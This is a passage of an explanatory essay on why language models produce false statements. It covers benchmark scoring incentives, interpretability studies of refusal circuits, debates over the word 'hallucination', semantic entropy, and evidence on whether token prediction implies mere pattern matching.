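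If a wrong answer costs three points, the same guess earns 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 3, or −2.2 points, and abstaining is much better. With a penalty of k points, answering pays only when the chance of being right is above k/(1 + k), which for a penalty of three is 75 per cent. Kalai and colleagues start from the threshold t and set the penalty at t/(1 − t). (They print a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75 per cent, but their formula gives 3.)

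"Why Language Models Hallucinate" (Kalai et al., 2025) examined ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its scale could still rank "I don't know" below a passable answer with made-up details. Scores like these can affect a model's weights directly, when developers use them as rewards in reinforcement learning, or indirectly, when developers keep whichever version of a model scores best.

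The proposed remedy is to change the main benchmarks rather than add special tests for false answers, which developers can ignore. Each question would state its confidence threshold and the penalty for a wrong answer, as some human exams have done, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT. If the penalty is stated, one model can do well at every threshold by answering more or less often, so developers don't have to choose in advance how cautious to make it, as they do when the penalty is unstated.

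### A default towards declining

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic examined what happens inside a model when it declines to answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), they studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from October 2024. They built an approximate copy of it out of "features", patterns of internal activity that a person can usually label by looking at the texts that activate them. They traced which features strengthened or suppressed others, then tested the result by turning features up or down in the original model.

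The model completed the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball" when the prompt lacked the usual chat format. When the chat format was used to ask which sport Michael Batkin plays, the output was an apology and a statement that the model could find no definitive record of such a sports figure. Only the prompt had changed, not the weights.

In the chat format, a group of "can't answer" features appears to be active by default. Features that respond to the format activate this group, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen it. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppress the group, and the model answers "Basketball". When the experimenters turned up the known-answer features in the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they turned the same features down in the question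 about Jordan, the model sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical" instead of a sport.

This mechanism can misfire. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. Some of the known-answer features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. The name was probably familiar enough to switch off the default, even though the model could not reliably connect it to a paper. The model declined when asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study.

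The circuit is only part of the explanation. Lindsey and colleagues needed strong interventions to get these effects, and turning up the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. They estimate that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. Another study on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread found that an "I don't know" feature became more active when the model was playing a child, even though the model could answer the question in its normal role. The signal therefore depends on the character the model is writing as well as on what its weights contain.

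*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) points to something similar in other models. It tested ten open models from five families and measured how often they answered when they should have abstained. Moderately strengthening an intervention on the circuit lowered this rate in all ten, from 38 to 15 per cent in one Qwen model but only from 43 to 41 per cent in one of Google's Gemma models. In eight of the ten, extremely strong settings undid most or all of the improvement.

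### How often late-2026 models err and abstain

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 version of a factual test by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, covers subjects such as law, health, business and software engineering. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and abstentions count as zero. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the most right answers, 68 per cent, but its net score was 46.

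The table's other figures are calculated from those Artificial Analysis publishes, so they are approximate. The last three columns show the score each model would get under different penalties for a wrong answer.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered | Score, no penalty | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 68% | 22% | 10% | 68 | 46 | 2 |
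| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 59% | 5% | 37% | 59 | 54 | 45 |

Claude leads under the scoring that most benchmarks used in 2025, and Gemini leads when the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about half a point. When Claude did not answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer instead of declining about 69 per cent of the time. The figure was 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent, the lowest of all, for Gemini 4 Argon. These rates are a poor guide to everyday use, because the questions are difficult and the October version dropped those that had become too easy.

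Even so, models have improved a great deal in a year. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero, meaning they were right barely more often than wrong. Dropping the easy questions lowered most scores, so the rise to 54 probably understates the gain.

Newer models don't always do better. Anthropic reports that when answering factual questions without access to sources, Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower.

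Some tests now penalise false statements in the way that Kalai and colleagues wanted. Artificial Analysis runs a legal benchmark that gives no credit to work containing a serious fabrication, even if the work meets every other criterion. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes that model's rise on the company's general index partly to fewer false answers, so caution now seems to help a model in at least one prominent ranking. But nobody can tell from these scores whether the new grading caused the improvement, because developers changed much else in the same year. A model that often abstains also does not necessarily adjust to the penalty it is told about, a distinction that *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) draws for open models.

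Retrieval helps by supplying facts that the weights lack, and Lin reports large gains from it on FreshQA. But Kalai and colleagues point out that the usual scoring still rewards a guess when a search finds nothing useful. Search also doesn't help a model count letters, and Artificial Analysis notes that it works only if the model knows enough to look for the right thing.

### Objections and replies

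*Innovation* (2026) points out that in Kalai and Vempala's earlier framework, a fact is any statement that the source of the training text could contain. A model trained on Wikipedia would then be in error whenever it produced a true sentence that isn't in Wikipedia. The 2025 version avoids this by classing statements as valid or invalid from the start, and a valid statement need not occur in any training text. Someone else must still decide which statements are valid, and the framework treats a date that is off by one day as no better than one off by six months. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that sorting answers into correct, incorrect and "I don't know" is crude.

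According to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the paper for a general audience, false statements are avoidable despite the theorem, because a model can abstain. The paper describes a system that would avoid them entirely by looking up a fixed list of questions in a database, doing arithmetic with a calculator, and answering "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI also argues that better accuracy alone won't solve the problem, since some questions have no answer that anyone could find. The database example is sound, but it doesn't show that a general-purpose assistant could be that reliable and still be useful. Kalai and colleagues cite proofs that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid text or fail to produce the full range of valid text.

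The part of the argument about grading has weaker support than the part about pre-training. In a talk with the same title as the paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala called the work "entirely theoretical". The paper proves that guessing is the best policy under the usual scoring, but it does not compare a model trained with a penalty for wrong answers to one trained without it. Claude 3.5 Haiku also does not fit a simple version of the argument well, because its developers made it decline by default while most benchmarks rewarded guessing. One could reply that benchmarks create pressure to guess, which developers can resist by accepting a somewhat lower score.

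The argument about incentives explains the Karpathy error less well. Haiku had a mechanism for declining, but it failed because a familiar name affected it the way a known answer would. A better scoring rule might make such a model more cautious overall, but the model would still have to distinguish what its weights can supply from what they can't. Measurement can show how well a model's internal signals track that difference.

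### What comes from prediction and what from grading

The bound is a strong reason to think that prediction itself causes part of the problem. A base model that matches the frequencies of human text will state birthdays about as often as people do, even for people whose birthdays it had no chance to learn. More data would reduce the number of unseen facts, but some would remain.

An assistant doesn't have to match those frequencies, and how often it states a falsehood instead of declining depends largely on what its developers reward. Haiku's two responses about Michael Batkin show that the same weights can produce both behaviours. The gap between 4 and 69 per cent among current models is hard to attribute to next-token prediction, which they all share. It more likely reflects differences in post-training, including how many correct answers each company will give up to avoid wrong ones. Benchmark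 scoring probably influences that choice, but no one has measured by how much.

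## Is "hallucination" the right word for these errors?

Computer-vision researchers were using the word "hallucination" in a positive sense by 2000. A program that enlarges a blurry photograph has to invent pixels the camera never recorded, and the researchers wanted it to invent plausible ones. *AI Hallucinations* (Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta, 2024) recounts how the word later became a criticism of programs that reported objects not in the picture.

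The word "hallucination" next spread to machine translation, where Koehn and Knowles noted in 2017 that neural systems often produced fluent sentences unrelated to the input. By 2020, researchers working on summaries were using it for any content unfaithful to the original document. They distinguished two types, intrinsic and extrinsic. *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs* (Berberette, Hutchins and Sadovnik, 2024) illustrates both with translations of a Spanish sentence about a boy who jumped over a creek. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, such as by saying that a girl jumped over a river. An extrinsic hallucination adds something the source neither supports nor rules out, such as that the creek was large.

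A question about someone's birthday comes with no source text to check the answer against, so from about 2021 some papers defined hallucination as a plausible statement that is factually wrong. Maleki and colleagues found hardly any definitions outside computer science before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but within a year there were dozens in medicine alone.

### How the definitions conflict

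Maleki and colleagues searched 14 databases and collected 333 definitions of hallucination from papers published up to October 2023. They found no agreement even within a single task. Papers on translation, for example, variously describe hallucinated output as irrelevant, inadequate or abnormal.

Suppose a newspaper article misprints the year of the Moon landing as 1968. A model's summary of the article repeats the wrong year and adds that Armstrong came from Ohio, which is true but not in the article. Someone who defines hallucination as unfaithfulness to the source would count only the remark about Ohio, and someone who defines it as factual error would count only the year. A few definitions compare the output with the training data instead, so they could count a true statement that is missing from that data.

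Some definitions of hallucination include a claim about the model's mind. One from 2022 covers inaccurate facts that a model "falsely believes to be correct", and one from 2023 refers to a distortion of perception. Another from 2023 covers text produced without a solid conceptual framework, so a critic who thinks models have no concepts would have to count all their output as hallucination.

These differences make results hard to combine. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a review of 21 sources, did not pool their figures, partly because the sources defined hallucination differently. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in their titles from five leading conferences. Only 35 per cent defined it as a confident or plausible error. Kim and colleagues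 also surveyed 24 of the papers' first authors. All but one thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, such as "I don't know", but only four said they had done so in their own work.

### What the word implies

In psychiatry, a hallucination is a sensory experience without an external cause, such as hearing a voice when nobody is speaking. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, object that language models have no sensory experiences and so cannot mistake them for real ones. They are right about the literal meaning, though if a chatbot gives a wrong date of birth, few users would think it had seen the date somewhere. Confusion seems more likely with models that also take images. If a model reports a tumour that isn't in a scan, a reader might well think it saw one.

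The word also suggests that something has failed. In Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, three philosophers from the University of Glasgow give the example of Macbeth, whose normally reliable eyesight fails when he sees a dagger floating in the air. They argue that nothing comparable fails in a chatbot, which produces false sentences in the same way as true ones.

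The mechanism supports them here. In the toy example about the Moon, the model produces "Buzz Aldrin" about one time in ten, using the same softmax and the same kind of draw that produce "Neil Armstrong". Some published work still describes a fault in the process. For example, *Beyond Discrimination*, a paper on AI in forensic psychiatry, associates hallucinations with "disruptions" in language generation.

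But critics of the word can overstate the point. In United Nations University's *The Concern Around Saying AI 'Hallucinates'*, Tshilidzi Marwala rightly traces false output to the design of the models, but also writes that they lack an inherent mechanism for saying "I don't know". Claude 3.5 Haiku had such a mechanism after post-training, and it gave a false answer about Karpathy because that mechanism misfired, which is at least somewhat like a breakdown.

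Psychiatrists also object that the metaphor associates a software defect with a symptom of mental illness. Maleki and colleagues cite an article by Østergaard and others in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* that warns of stigma, particularly for people with schizophrenia. Hatem, Simmons and Thornton (2023) share this concern in *A Call to Address AI "Hallucinations"* and propose "AI misinformation" instead. It is hard to say how much the metaphor harms patients, but this objection would apply even if everyone fully understood the technology.

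Marwala and the Glasgow philosophers also argue that the word shifts blame. If a chatbot "hallucinates" a court case, the chatbot seems to be at fault, rather than the company that built it or the lawyer who cited the case without checking it. They have a point about companies, because the rewards a company chooses affect how often a model guesses. However, a different verb may not help much, since "the chatbot fabricated a case" still blames the chatbot.

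### Confabulation, bullshit and fabrication

Smith and colleagues recommend "confabulation". In psychiatry, people who confabulate fill gaps in their memory with false details without realizing that the details are false. This can happen in dementia or after a brain injury. Smith and colleagues think the term more accurately describes how language models fill gaps and does not imply consciousness, though they admit that it is less familiar and less vivid than "hallucination".

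"Confabulation" replaces a claim about perception with one about memory. Smith and colleagues define it as producing a false memory without intent to deceive, and people normally believe their false memories. *Large Language Models are Null-Shot Learners* (2024) extends the analogy to belief. It studies prompts that refer to a nonexistent section and suggests that models "may honestly believe" that the section is there. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* is more careful and limits the likeness to behaviour, because language models have no memory of events in their own past.

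Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024), in *Confabulation*, also prefer "confabulation" to "hallucination", though they concede that both words are anthropomorphic and come from psychiatry. One of their reasons is that healthy people confabulate too, when they fill out a story with details they don't quite remember. They therefore compared hallucinated and accurate text using a classifier trained to recognise stories on Reddit, and found that the hallucinated text was more story-like in all three collections of dialogue they examined.

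The evidence about language models is weaker than this sounds. The largest gap, 0.62 against 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1, came from a collection of responses written by people. In the collection of ChatGPT's hallucinated responses, the gap was only 0.655 against 0.638.

Berberette and colleagues accept "confabulation" as a general term and add several other terms from psychology. When they prompted Meta's LLaMA-2 7B for a source for its description of detritivores, animals that eat dead matter, the output cited a paper that doesn't exist. They call this "source amnesia". A person with source amnesia once knew the source and forgot it, but training may never have linked the model's description to any particular document. Berberette and colleagues criticise "hallucination" for suggesting experience and intention, yet they define a model's confabulation as output generated "with the intention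 of accurately fulfilling the user's prompt".

The Glasgow philosophers want to call the output "bullshit", in a sense that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt made popular. A liar keeps track of the truth to hide it, while a bullshitter doesn't care whether a statement is true. They reason that a chatbot cannot care about anything and is built to produce convincing text, so it bullshits even when its output is true. Johnson and Hyland-Wood adopt the same term in *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024).

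One objection to calling a chatbot's output "bullshit" is that a pocket calculator can't care about truth either, and nobody calls its sums bullshit. A possible reply is that a chatbot's text looks like a person's sincere statement, while a calculator's display doesn't. That seems to explain why the word is tempting, but it also means that "bullshit" describes the impression made on a reader at least as much as the process that produced the text.

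The claim that nothing ties the output to truth fits base models best. Once developers have rewarded a model for correct answers, its output depends at least partly on what is true, though the model may still not care about truth. "Bullshit" also covers both Gemini 4 Argon, which rarely guessed on the Artificial Analysis test, and Claude Fable 5.1, which usually did, so the word doesn't help a user choose between them. In *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, Routledge calls instead for memorable concepts that identify specific types of bad output.

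"Fabrication" may be the most popular alternative. Kim and colleagues cite a study of researchers' views in which about 40 per cent preferred it. Emsley (2023), who edits the journal *Schizophrenia*, argues in *ChatGPT* for "fabrications and falsifications". In science, both words are terms for misconduct, so they suggest intent, which "confabulation" was supposed to avoid. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* stipulates that "fabrication" doesn't imply that the model means to deceive. It uses the word only for sources, data or documents that don't exist, and keeps "hallucination" for output that conflicts with the input, the cited sources or verifiable information. The distinction is useful because a reader can check whether a cited paper exists without deciding anything about the model's mind.

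### Two meanings of "confabulation"

Researchers who agree on a substitute for "hallucination" may not mean the same thing by it. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use "confabulation" for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib might sometimes give the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes an incorrect one, KRAS G12D. They exclude errors that a model makes consistently because its training text contained them.

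To detect arbitrary answers, they measure how widely a model's answers vary in meaning. They sample several answers to a question, ten in most of their tests, and group those that mean the same thing. "Paris" and "It's Paris" go into one group because each implies the other. They then calculate the entropy, a standard measure of spread, over the groups:

semantic entropy = −Σ p(meaning) × ln p(meaning)

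In the simplest version, p is the share of answers in each group. If all ten answers mean "Paris", the semantic entropy is 0. Seven answers of G12C and three of G12D give about 0.61, and ten different birthdays give 2.30. Entropy calculated over exact wordings would also be high for ten different phrasings of "Paris", even though they all agree.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in 30 combinations of models and question sets. Their score was the probability that a wrong answer gets a higher entropy than a right one, so guessing would score 0.5. Semantic entropy scored 0.790 and ordinary entropy 0.691. The method can still group answers incorrectly. For example, it treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers. If a model gives the same false answer every time, its semantic entropy is zero.

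Kim and colleagues use "confabulation" in nearly the opposite sense, although Yarin Gal of Oxford University co-wrote both papers. They take a question that a model has answered wrongly and ask it again in up to 30 paraphrases, with different instructions and five sampling settings, none of which adds information. They call the error a "semantic illusion" if any attempt gives the right answer, and a "confabulation" if every attempt is wrong and none expresses uncertainty.

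| What the model does when asked repeatedly | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Gives various answers, some of them right | Confabulation | Semantic illusion |
| Gives various answers, all confident and wrong | Confabulation | Confabulation |
| Gives the same wrong answer confidently every time | Not a confabulation | Confabulation |

"Semantic illusion" comes from psychology too. Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, even though they know it was Noah. The comparison is loose, because the question about Moses contains a false assumption and the questions in the experiment need not contain one.

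Kim and colleagues tested two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, on factual questions without access to sources. When they asked only for an answer, 62 per cent of the errors were semantic illusions and 36 per cent were confabulations. When they also invited the models to say "I don't know", confabulations fell to 4 per cent and expressed uncertainty rose from 2 to 32 per cent. The models would therefore express doubt about most of the apparently stubborn errors if invited to do so.

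They also evaluated 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. The seven that rely on estimates of uncertainty corrected about 30 per cent of the semantic illusions they detected but only about 4 per cent of the confabulations. Methods that supplied outside facts corrected about 20 per cent of confabulations. The definitions explain part of the gap between the two kinds of error, since an error should be easier to correct when the model sometimes answers the question correctly, but Kim and colleagues point out that the gap also appears with methods that never reword the question.

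A bigger problem is that one right answer may be luck. A model guessing at random among ten plausible answers would have about a 96 per cent chance of being right at least once in 30 attempts, which is enough for the test to classify the error as a semantic illusion. If it were guessing among 365 possible birthdays, the chance would be only 8 per cent. For its median semantic illusion in the experiment, Gemma answered just 17 per cent of paraphrases correctly, and Llama 13 per cent, so some of these illusions may well have been guesses. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that more paraphrases can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse.

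### Is every output a hallucination?

Some critics conclude that everything a language model produces is a hallucination, and that people object only to the false part. Johnson and Hyland-Wood dislike the word but defend much the same idea. They argue that calling an output a hallucination is a human judgement made afterwards, and that outputs can't be meaningfully separated from one another "because there is no algorithm for truth".

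This is right about the process, and it corrects the idea that false answers come from a separate faulty part. Nobody can establish whether a sentence is false by looking only at the model, either. "Armstrong was born in Ohio" is true because of where Armstrong was born, whether a model or a person writes it.

The model's internal values may still differ between true and false answers. A chess program chooses good and bad moves by the same procedure, but the numbers it computes along the way may show that one choice was close and another was clear. Semantic entropy measures something similar using only a model's answers. Farquhar and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the model's final internal vector to predict whether an answer was correct. It scored 0.687, well above chance, but did worse on kinds of questions it hadn't been trained on. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the "known answer"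 features helped cause the answer.

None of these methods is an algorithm for truth, but a detector only has to be right more often than chance. Johnson and Hyland-Wood's argument is stronger for errors that a model repeats consistently. They gave ChatGPT, Llama 3, Claude and Gemini the same prompts and got quite similar false answers, which they attribute to similar designs and training data. A falsehood that many websites repeat could produce low entropy and perhaps much the same internal activity as a fact. Even so, Kim and colleagues found that methods that use internal signals detected confabulations better than semantic illusions, while methods that relied on the wording of the answer did worst on confabulations.

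The slogan also leaves people without a word for the problem they want to discuss. If correct and incorrect outputs are both hallucinations, a hospital can't use the word to ask how often a system invents test results.

### Keeping the word with a stated definition

Farquhar and colleagues keep "hallucination" because its wide adoption shows that it refers to an important phenomenon, although they agree that metaphors for language models need care. Johnson and Hyland-Wood note that the Cambridge Dictionary already lists a separate AI sense of the word. A new term would also split the literature. Someone searching only for "confabulation" would miss most of the relevant papers and find two incompatible definitions in the papers that use it.

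Keeping the word is defensible only if writers define it. The definition has to state whether output is judged against a source document, the user's request or the facts, and whether true but unsupported statements and answers that express doubt count. Most people who see the word in a headline won't have read a technical paper's definition, and writers can still draw on the everyday meaning when it suits them. These are real problems, but "confabulation" and "bullshit" would have them too. A plain description, such as "the cited paper does not exist", usually gives the reader more information than any of these terms.

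Which outputs count as hallucinations depends on the definition. Kim and colleagues define a hallucination as a confidently stated wrong answer, which covers each of the three birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai. Their definition excludes Claude 3.5 Haiku's apology for finding no record of Michael Batkin, as well as a summary's true but unsupported remark that Armstrong came from Ohio.

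## Does predicting tokens mean that a model only matches patterns?

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) criticized language models as "stochastic parrots". "Stochastic" means involving chance, and the term describes a system that stitches together pieces of language from its training text according to how likely they are to go together, "without any reference to meaning".

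The phrase comes at the end of an argument about how readers interpret text. People understand language by working out what the speaker believes and wants to convey, even when they know nothing about the speaker. They do the same with fluent text from a machine, and find a message that nobody put there. According to the 2021 paper, a language model's text has no communicative intent, model of the world or model of the reader's state of mind behind it, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener.

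Much of the discussion around the phrase "stochastic parrots" concerns harm. In one example, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after software mistranslated "good morning" in an Arabic Facebook post as "attack them" in Hebrew. The paper warns that fluent output hides such errors and that nobody is accountable for synthetic text. According to Lin, the phrase was shorthand for this broad critique and became a folk theory when people reused it as a general account of what models are.

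The writer Eryk Salvaggio notes in *🎯🦜* (2026) that Emily Bender and Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the paper, both returned to the phrase in essays in 2026. Bender also set out the underlying view that year in an encyclopedia article, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). ELIZA, a chatbot from 1966, used simple rules to turn "You hate me" into "What makes you think I hate you?" Bender grants that today's chatbots are more complex, but holds that they too only manipulate linguistic form. On this view, people who test a model for "reasoning" misread a system that models the distribution of words and repeatedly outputs likely ones. Bender adds that claims about capabilities are unsupported until someone has a theory of how the system does better than chance. That demand is reasonable, and research on the inside of models has begun to meet it.

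The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'* reports a lecture in which Bender went further. She said that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared asking a model to asking a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random stock answers. The basic sampling loop never checks an answer against the facts, but luck doesn't explain how often models answer correctly. A Magic 8 Ball does equally badly on every subject, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68 per cent of Artificial Analysis's difficult factual questions correctly.

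Evidence about what models can do bears on only some of the claims in the parrot argument. Accountability for a text depends on laws and companies, and would matter just as much if the text were always right. Ray and Guest (2026) defend the metaphor on similar grounds in *Contra Literacy-Laundering*. They are concerned with in what sense the models work and who bears the burden, rather than whether they work. Whether a model can intend anything depends partly on what an intention is. But experimenters can test the claim that a language model produces text without any model of the world.

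### What the training objective leaves open

A popular version of the argument treats the training objective as a full account of what a model does, a mistake Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. Addition is a counterexample. Suppose the training text contains millions of sums. After "4,817 + 2,966 =", a model's penalty is lowest if it puts all its probability on 7,783. It could do this by memorising the sum, guessing from similar sums, or adding. The penalty is the same in each case, but only a model that adds will do well on sums it has never seen.

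Predicting one token at a time is also less short-sighted than it sounds. By the product rule, a model whose next-token probabilities were all exactly right would also give every whole document the right probability. Real models' probabilities are only approximately right, and small errors might build up over a long passage. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) therefore examines how well a model trained to predict the next token can generate the next k tokens.

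The proof adapts an old theorem by Andrew Yao about random bits. Suppose some program could tell the model's k-token passages from real ones. At some point in the passage, it must favour continuations to which the model gives too little probability. Using its output to adjust the probabilities there would lower the average next-token penalty. So if training has already made every improvement of this kind, no such program can exist. Real passages contain arguments whose conclusions follow and stories whose endings were set up earlier, so generated passages would have to contain them too, at least as far as such a program could check. The theorem doesn't show that any existing model has been trained this well, but it does show that the training objective doesn't limit a model to predicting the next word correctly while failing to keep the whole passage coherent.

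In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) object to the claim that a model is just predicting tokens. They ask why we shouldn't say instead that it is just multiplying numbers, and answer that developers tuned the numbers for predicting tokens, which gave the system that function. But post-training tunes the same system for answering questions and giving advice, so by the same reasoning it has acquired those functions too. They compare it to Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its maker started to redesign it for play, with colours and moulds. By contrast, they say WD-40 is still "just a water displacer" because, although many people use it as a lubricant, its maker designed it to displace water and seems never to have reworked the basic product for lubrication.

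WD-40 was developed to displace water, but it also lubricates hinges. What a product was made for is a fact about its history, and one has to try the product to learn what it can do. Similarly, the fact that a language model was trained to predict tokens doesn't show that it "just" predicts tokens. This argument leaves open how well the model answers questions.

Their argument about explanation is more useful here. A model trained to answer questions about baseball and one trained to give baking advice both predict tokens, so token prediction alone can't explain why the baseball model can say who pitched no-hitters in the 1970s but not how to whisk an egg. It is correct to say that the two models learned to predict different texts, but that explanation depends on what each model has learned, which the claim that models "just predict tokens" leaves out.

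Grzankowski and colleagues also distinguish the claim that language models just predict the next token from the claim that they are parrots. Parrots mimic sounds and don't predict words, and a system that predicts words could in principle be sensitive to meaning, so refuting one claim doesn't refute the other.

### What the probabilities mean after reinforcement learning

*"Next-token predictor" is the wrong mental model for LLMs* (Downes, 2026) recounts the blogger Garrin McGoldrick's comparison of two chess programs. (This Stephen Downes is an education writer, not the philosopher who wrote with Grzankowski.) One program gives the move a grandmaster would most likely play. The other gives the move most likely to win, and learned partly from games it generated by its own exploration. Both take in a position and return a move. McGoldrick thinks that it would be strange to call the second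 program a next-move predictor, and that current language models have become more like it.

A toy calculation shows how the probabilities change. In the invented position below, grandmasters usually play move A, but the rarely played move C wins more often.

| Move | Chance of winning | Probability after imitating grandmasters | After reinforcement learning (β = 0.05) | Reward only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
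| A | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0 |
| B | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0 |
| C | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.47 | 1 |

In pre-training, the average penalty is lowest when the probabilities match the frequencies in the training text. A good imitator therefore gives C a probability of 0.05, which is a correct forecast of what grandmasters do. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of whatever earned a reward. Developers often add a cost for moving far from the earlier model, and the best compromise between reward and cost then has this form:

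new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

The number β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the model's old probabilities. The reward here is the chance of winning. As β approaches zero, the probability of C approaches one.

The 0.47 in the table reflects how far training has come to favour move C, given where the model started and how it was rewarded. It matches neither how often grandmasters play C (5 per cent of the time) nor how often C wins (65 per cent), and it isn't a forecast of anything else. This may partly explain why reinforcement learning made GPT-4 less well calibrated. The model still computes a probability for each option from a prompt and fixed weights, but "predict" has become a misleading verb for what it does.

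The formula also shows that the result still depends on pre-training. An output with zero probability under the base model keeps zero probability whatever its reward, and an output that the base model almost never produces will almost never be sampled and rewarded. "Better" means only higher in reward. If human raters supply the reward, the probabilities shift towards answers that raters like, which may be incorrect.

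### A board inside the network

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of moves. The model received no picture of the board and no rules. Given part of a game that was not in its training data, it nearly always continued with a legal move.

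The model might have done this from surface statistics, such as which moves tend to follow which, or it might have kept track of the board. The experimenters looked for evidence of a board using probes, which are simple classifiers trained to extract information from a model's internal activity. They trained one probe per square to classify it as black, white or blank. Probes that could combine the activity in complicated ways worked well, but linear probes, which can only take weighted sums, did poorly.

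*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that Othello-GPT encodes each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than by colour, so every disc's label swaps after each move. With "mine", "yours" and "empty" as the labels, linear probes could also read the board. This matters because a complicated probe might compute part of the board itself, while a linear probe only takes a weighted sum and can't compute much.

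Even a perfect probe only shows that the information is present, and the network might never use it. So the experimenters changed the network's internal activity to match a different board, for example one with an extra disc, and left the list of moves alone. The model's predictions changed to fit the new board. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) reports that pushing the activity for an empty square in the "mine" direction was enough to alter the predicted moves, which shows that the board representation helps to cause them.

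*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains the finding with a story about a crow that overhears a game of Othello and calls out legal moves. The players then find two kinds of seeds outside the window, laid out in a grid that matches their board. The interventions are like moving a seed and hearing the crow call a different move.

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) criticises this method because 64 separately trained probes can't measure whether the squares fit together as one board. It also suggests that at least one earlier finding may have come from the probing itself. Its own tests used a different method on seven kinds of model trained on the game, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and the results supported the hypothesis.

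It is less clear how the network computes the state of the board. Later attempts to reverse-engineer an eight-layer Othello-GPT suggest that it uses many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board. For example, one rule might mark a player's disc as flipped if the opponent has just played on one side of it and already has a disc on the opposite side. People call this a "bag of heuristics". A single compact procedure may exist alongside the rules, but nobody has found one. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) takes the idea further by describing what individual neurons do with decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no questions about the board.

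The 2021 claim that a language model's text can't be based on any model of the world is wrong for Othello-GPT. Yet each of Othello-GPT's small rules looks a lot like pattern matching, so the same network can both match patterns and have a model of the board. A network that uses such rules could also fail on positions that none of them covers.

Othello is also an unusually easy case because a list of moves completely determines the board, whereas newspapers and web forums don't completely determine the world. Salvaggio reads the 2021 passage as saying that models reflect how people speak about the world instead of its actual state. Salvaggio argues that if an assistant system looks up whether a train has left, the model still only receives more text. That describes the system correctly, but a person who reads the departure board from home also relies on text and can still be right about the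 train.

### Choosing a rhyme in advance

A model produces one token at a time. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether Claude 3.5 Haiku also works things out one token at a time. They gave it the first line of a couplet, about someone who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", and the model wrote a second line ending with "a starving rabbit".

Features for "rabbit" and "habit", two possible rhymes, were active before the model produced the first word of the line. If the model had been improvising, activity related to "rabbit" should have appeared only near the end. When the experimenters suppressed the "rabbit" feature before the line began, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green" and no longer rhymed. The chosen word therefore affected the words before it as well as the ending.

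Next-token training can explain why a model would plan a rhyme in advance. The words in the middle of a rhymed line depend on how the poet meant the line to end, so a network that works out the ending early can predict them better. A couplet is short and the method works only on some prompts, so the result doesn't show how far ahead a model can plan in a long proof or a business strategy. It does show that a system that outputs one token at a time can prepare for later ones.

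### Beyond familiar cases

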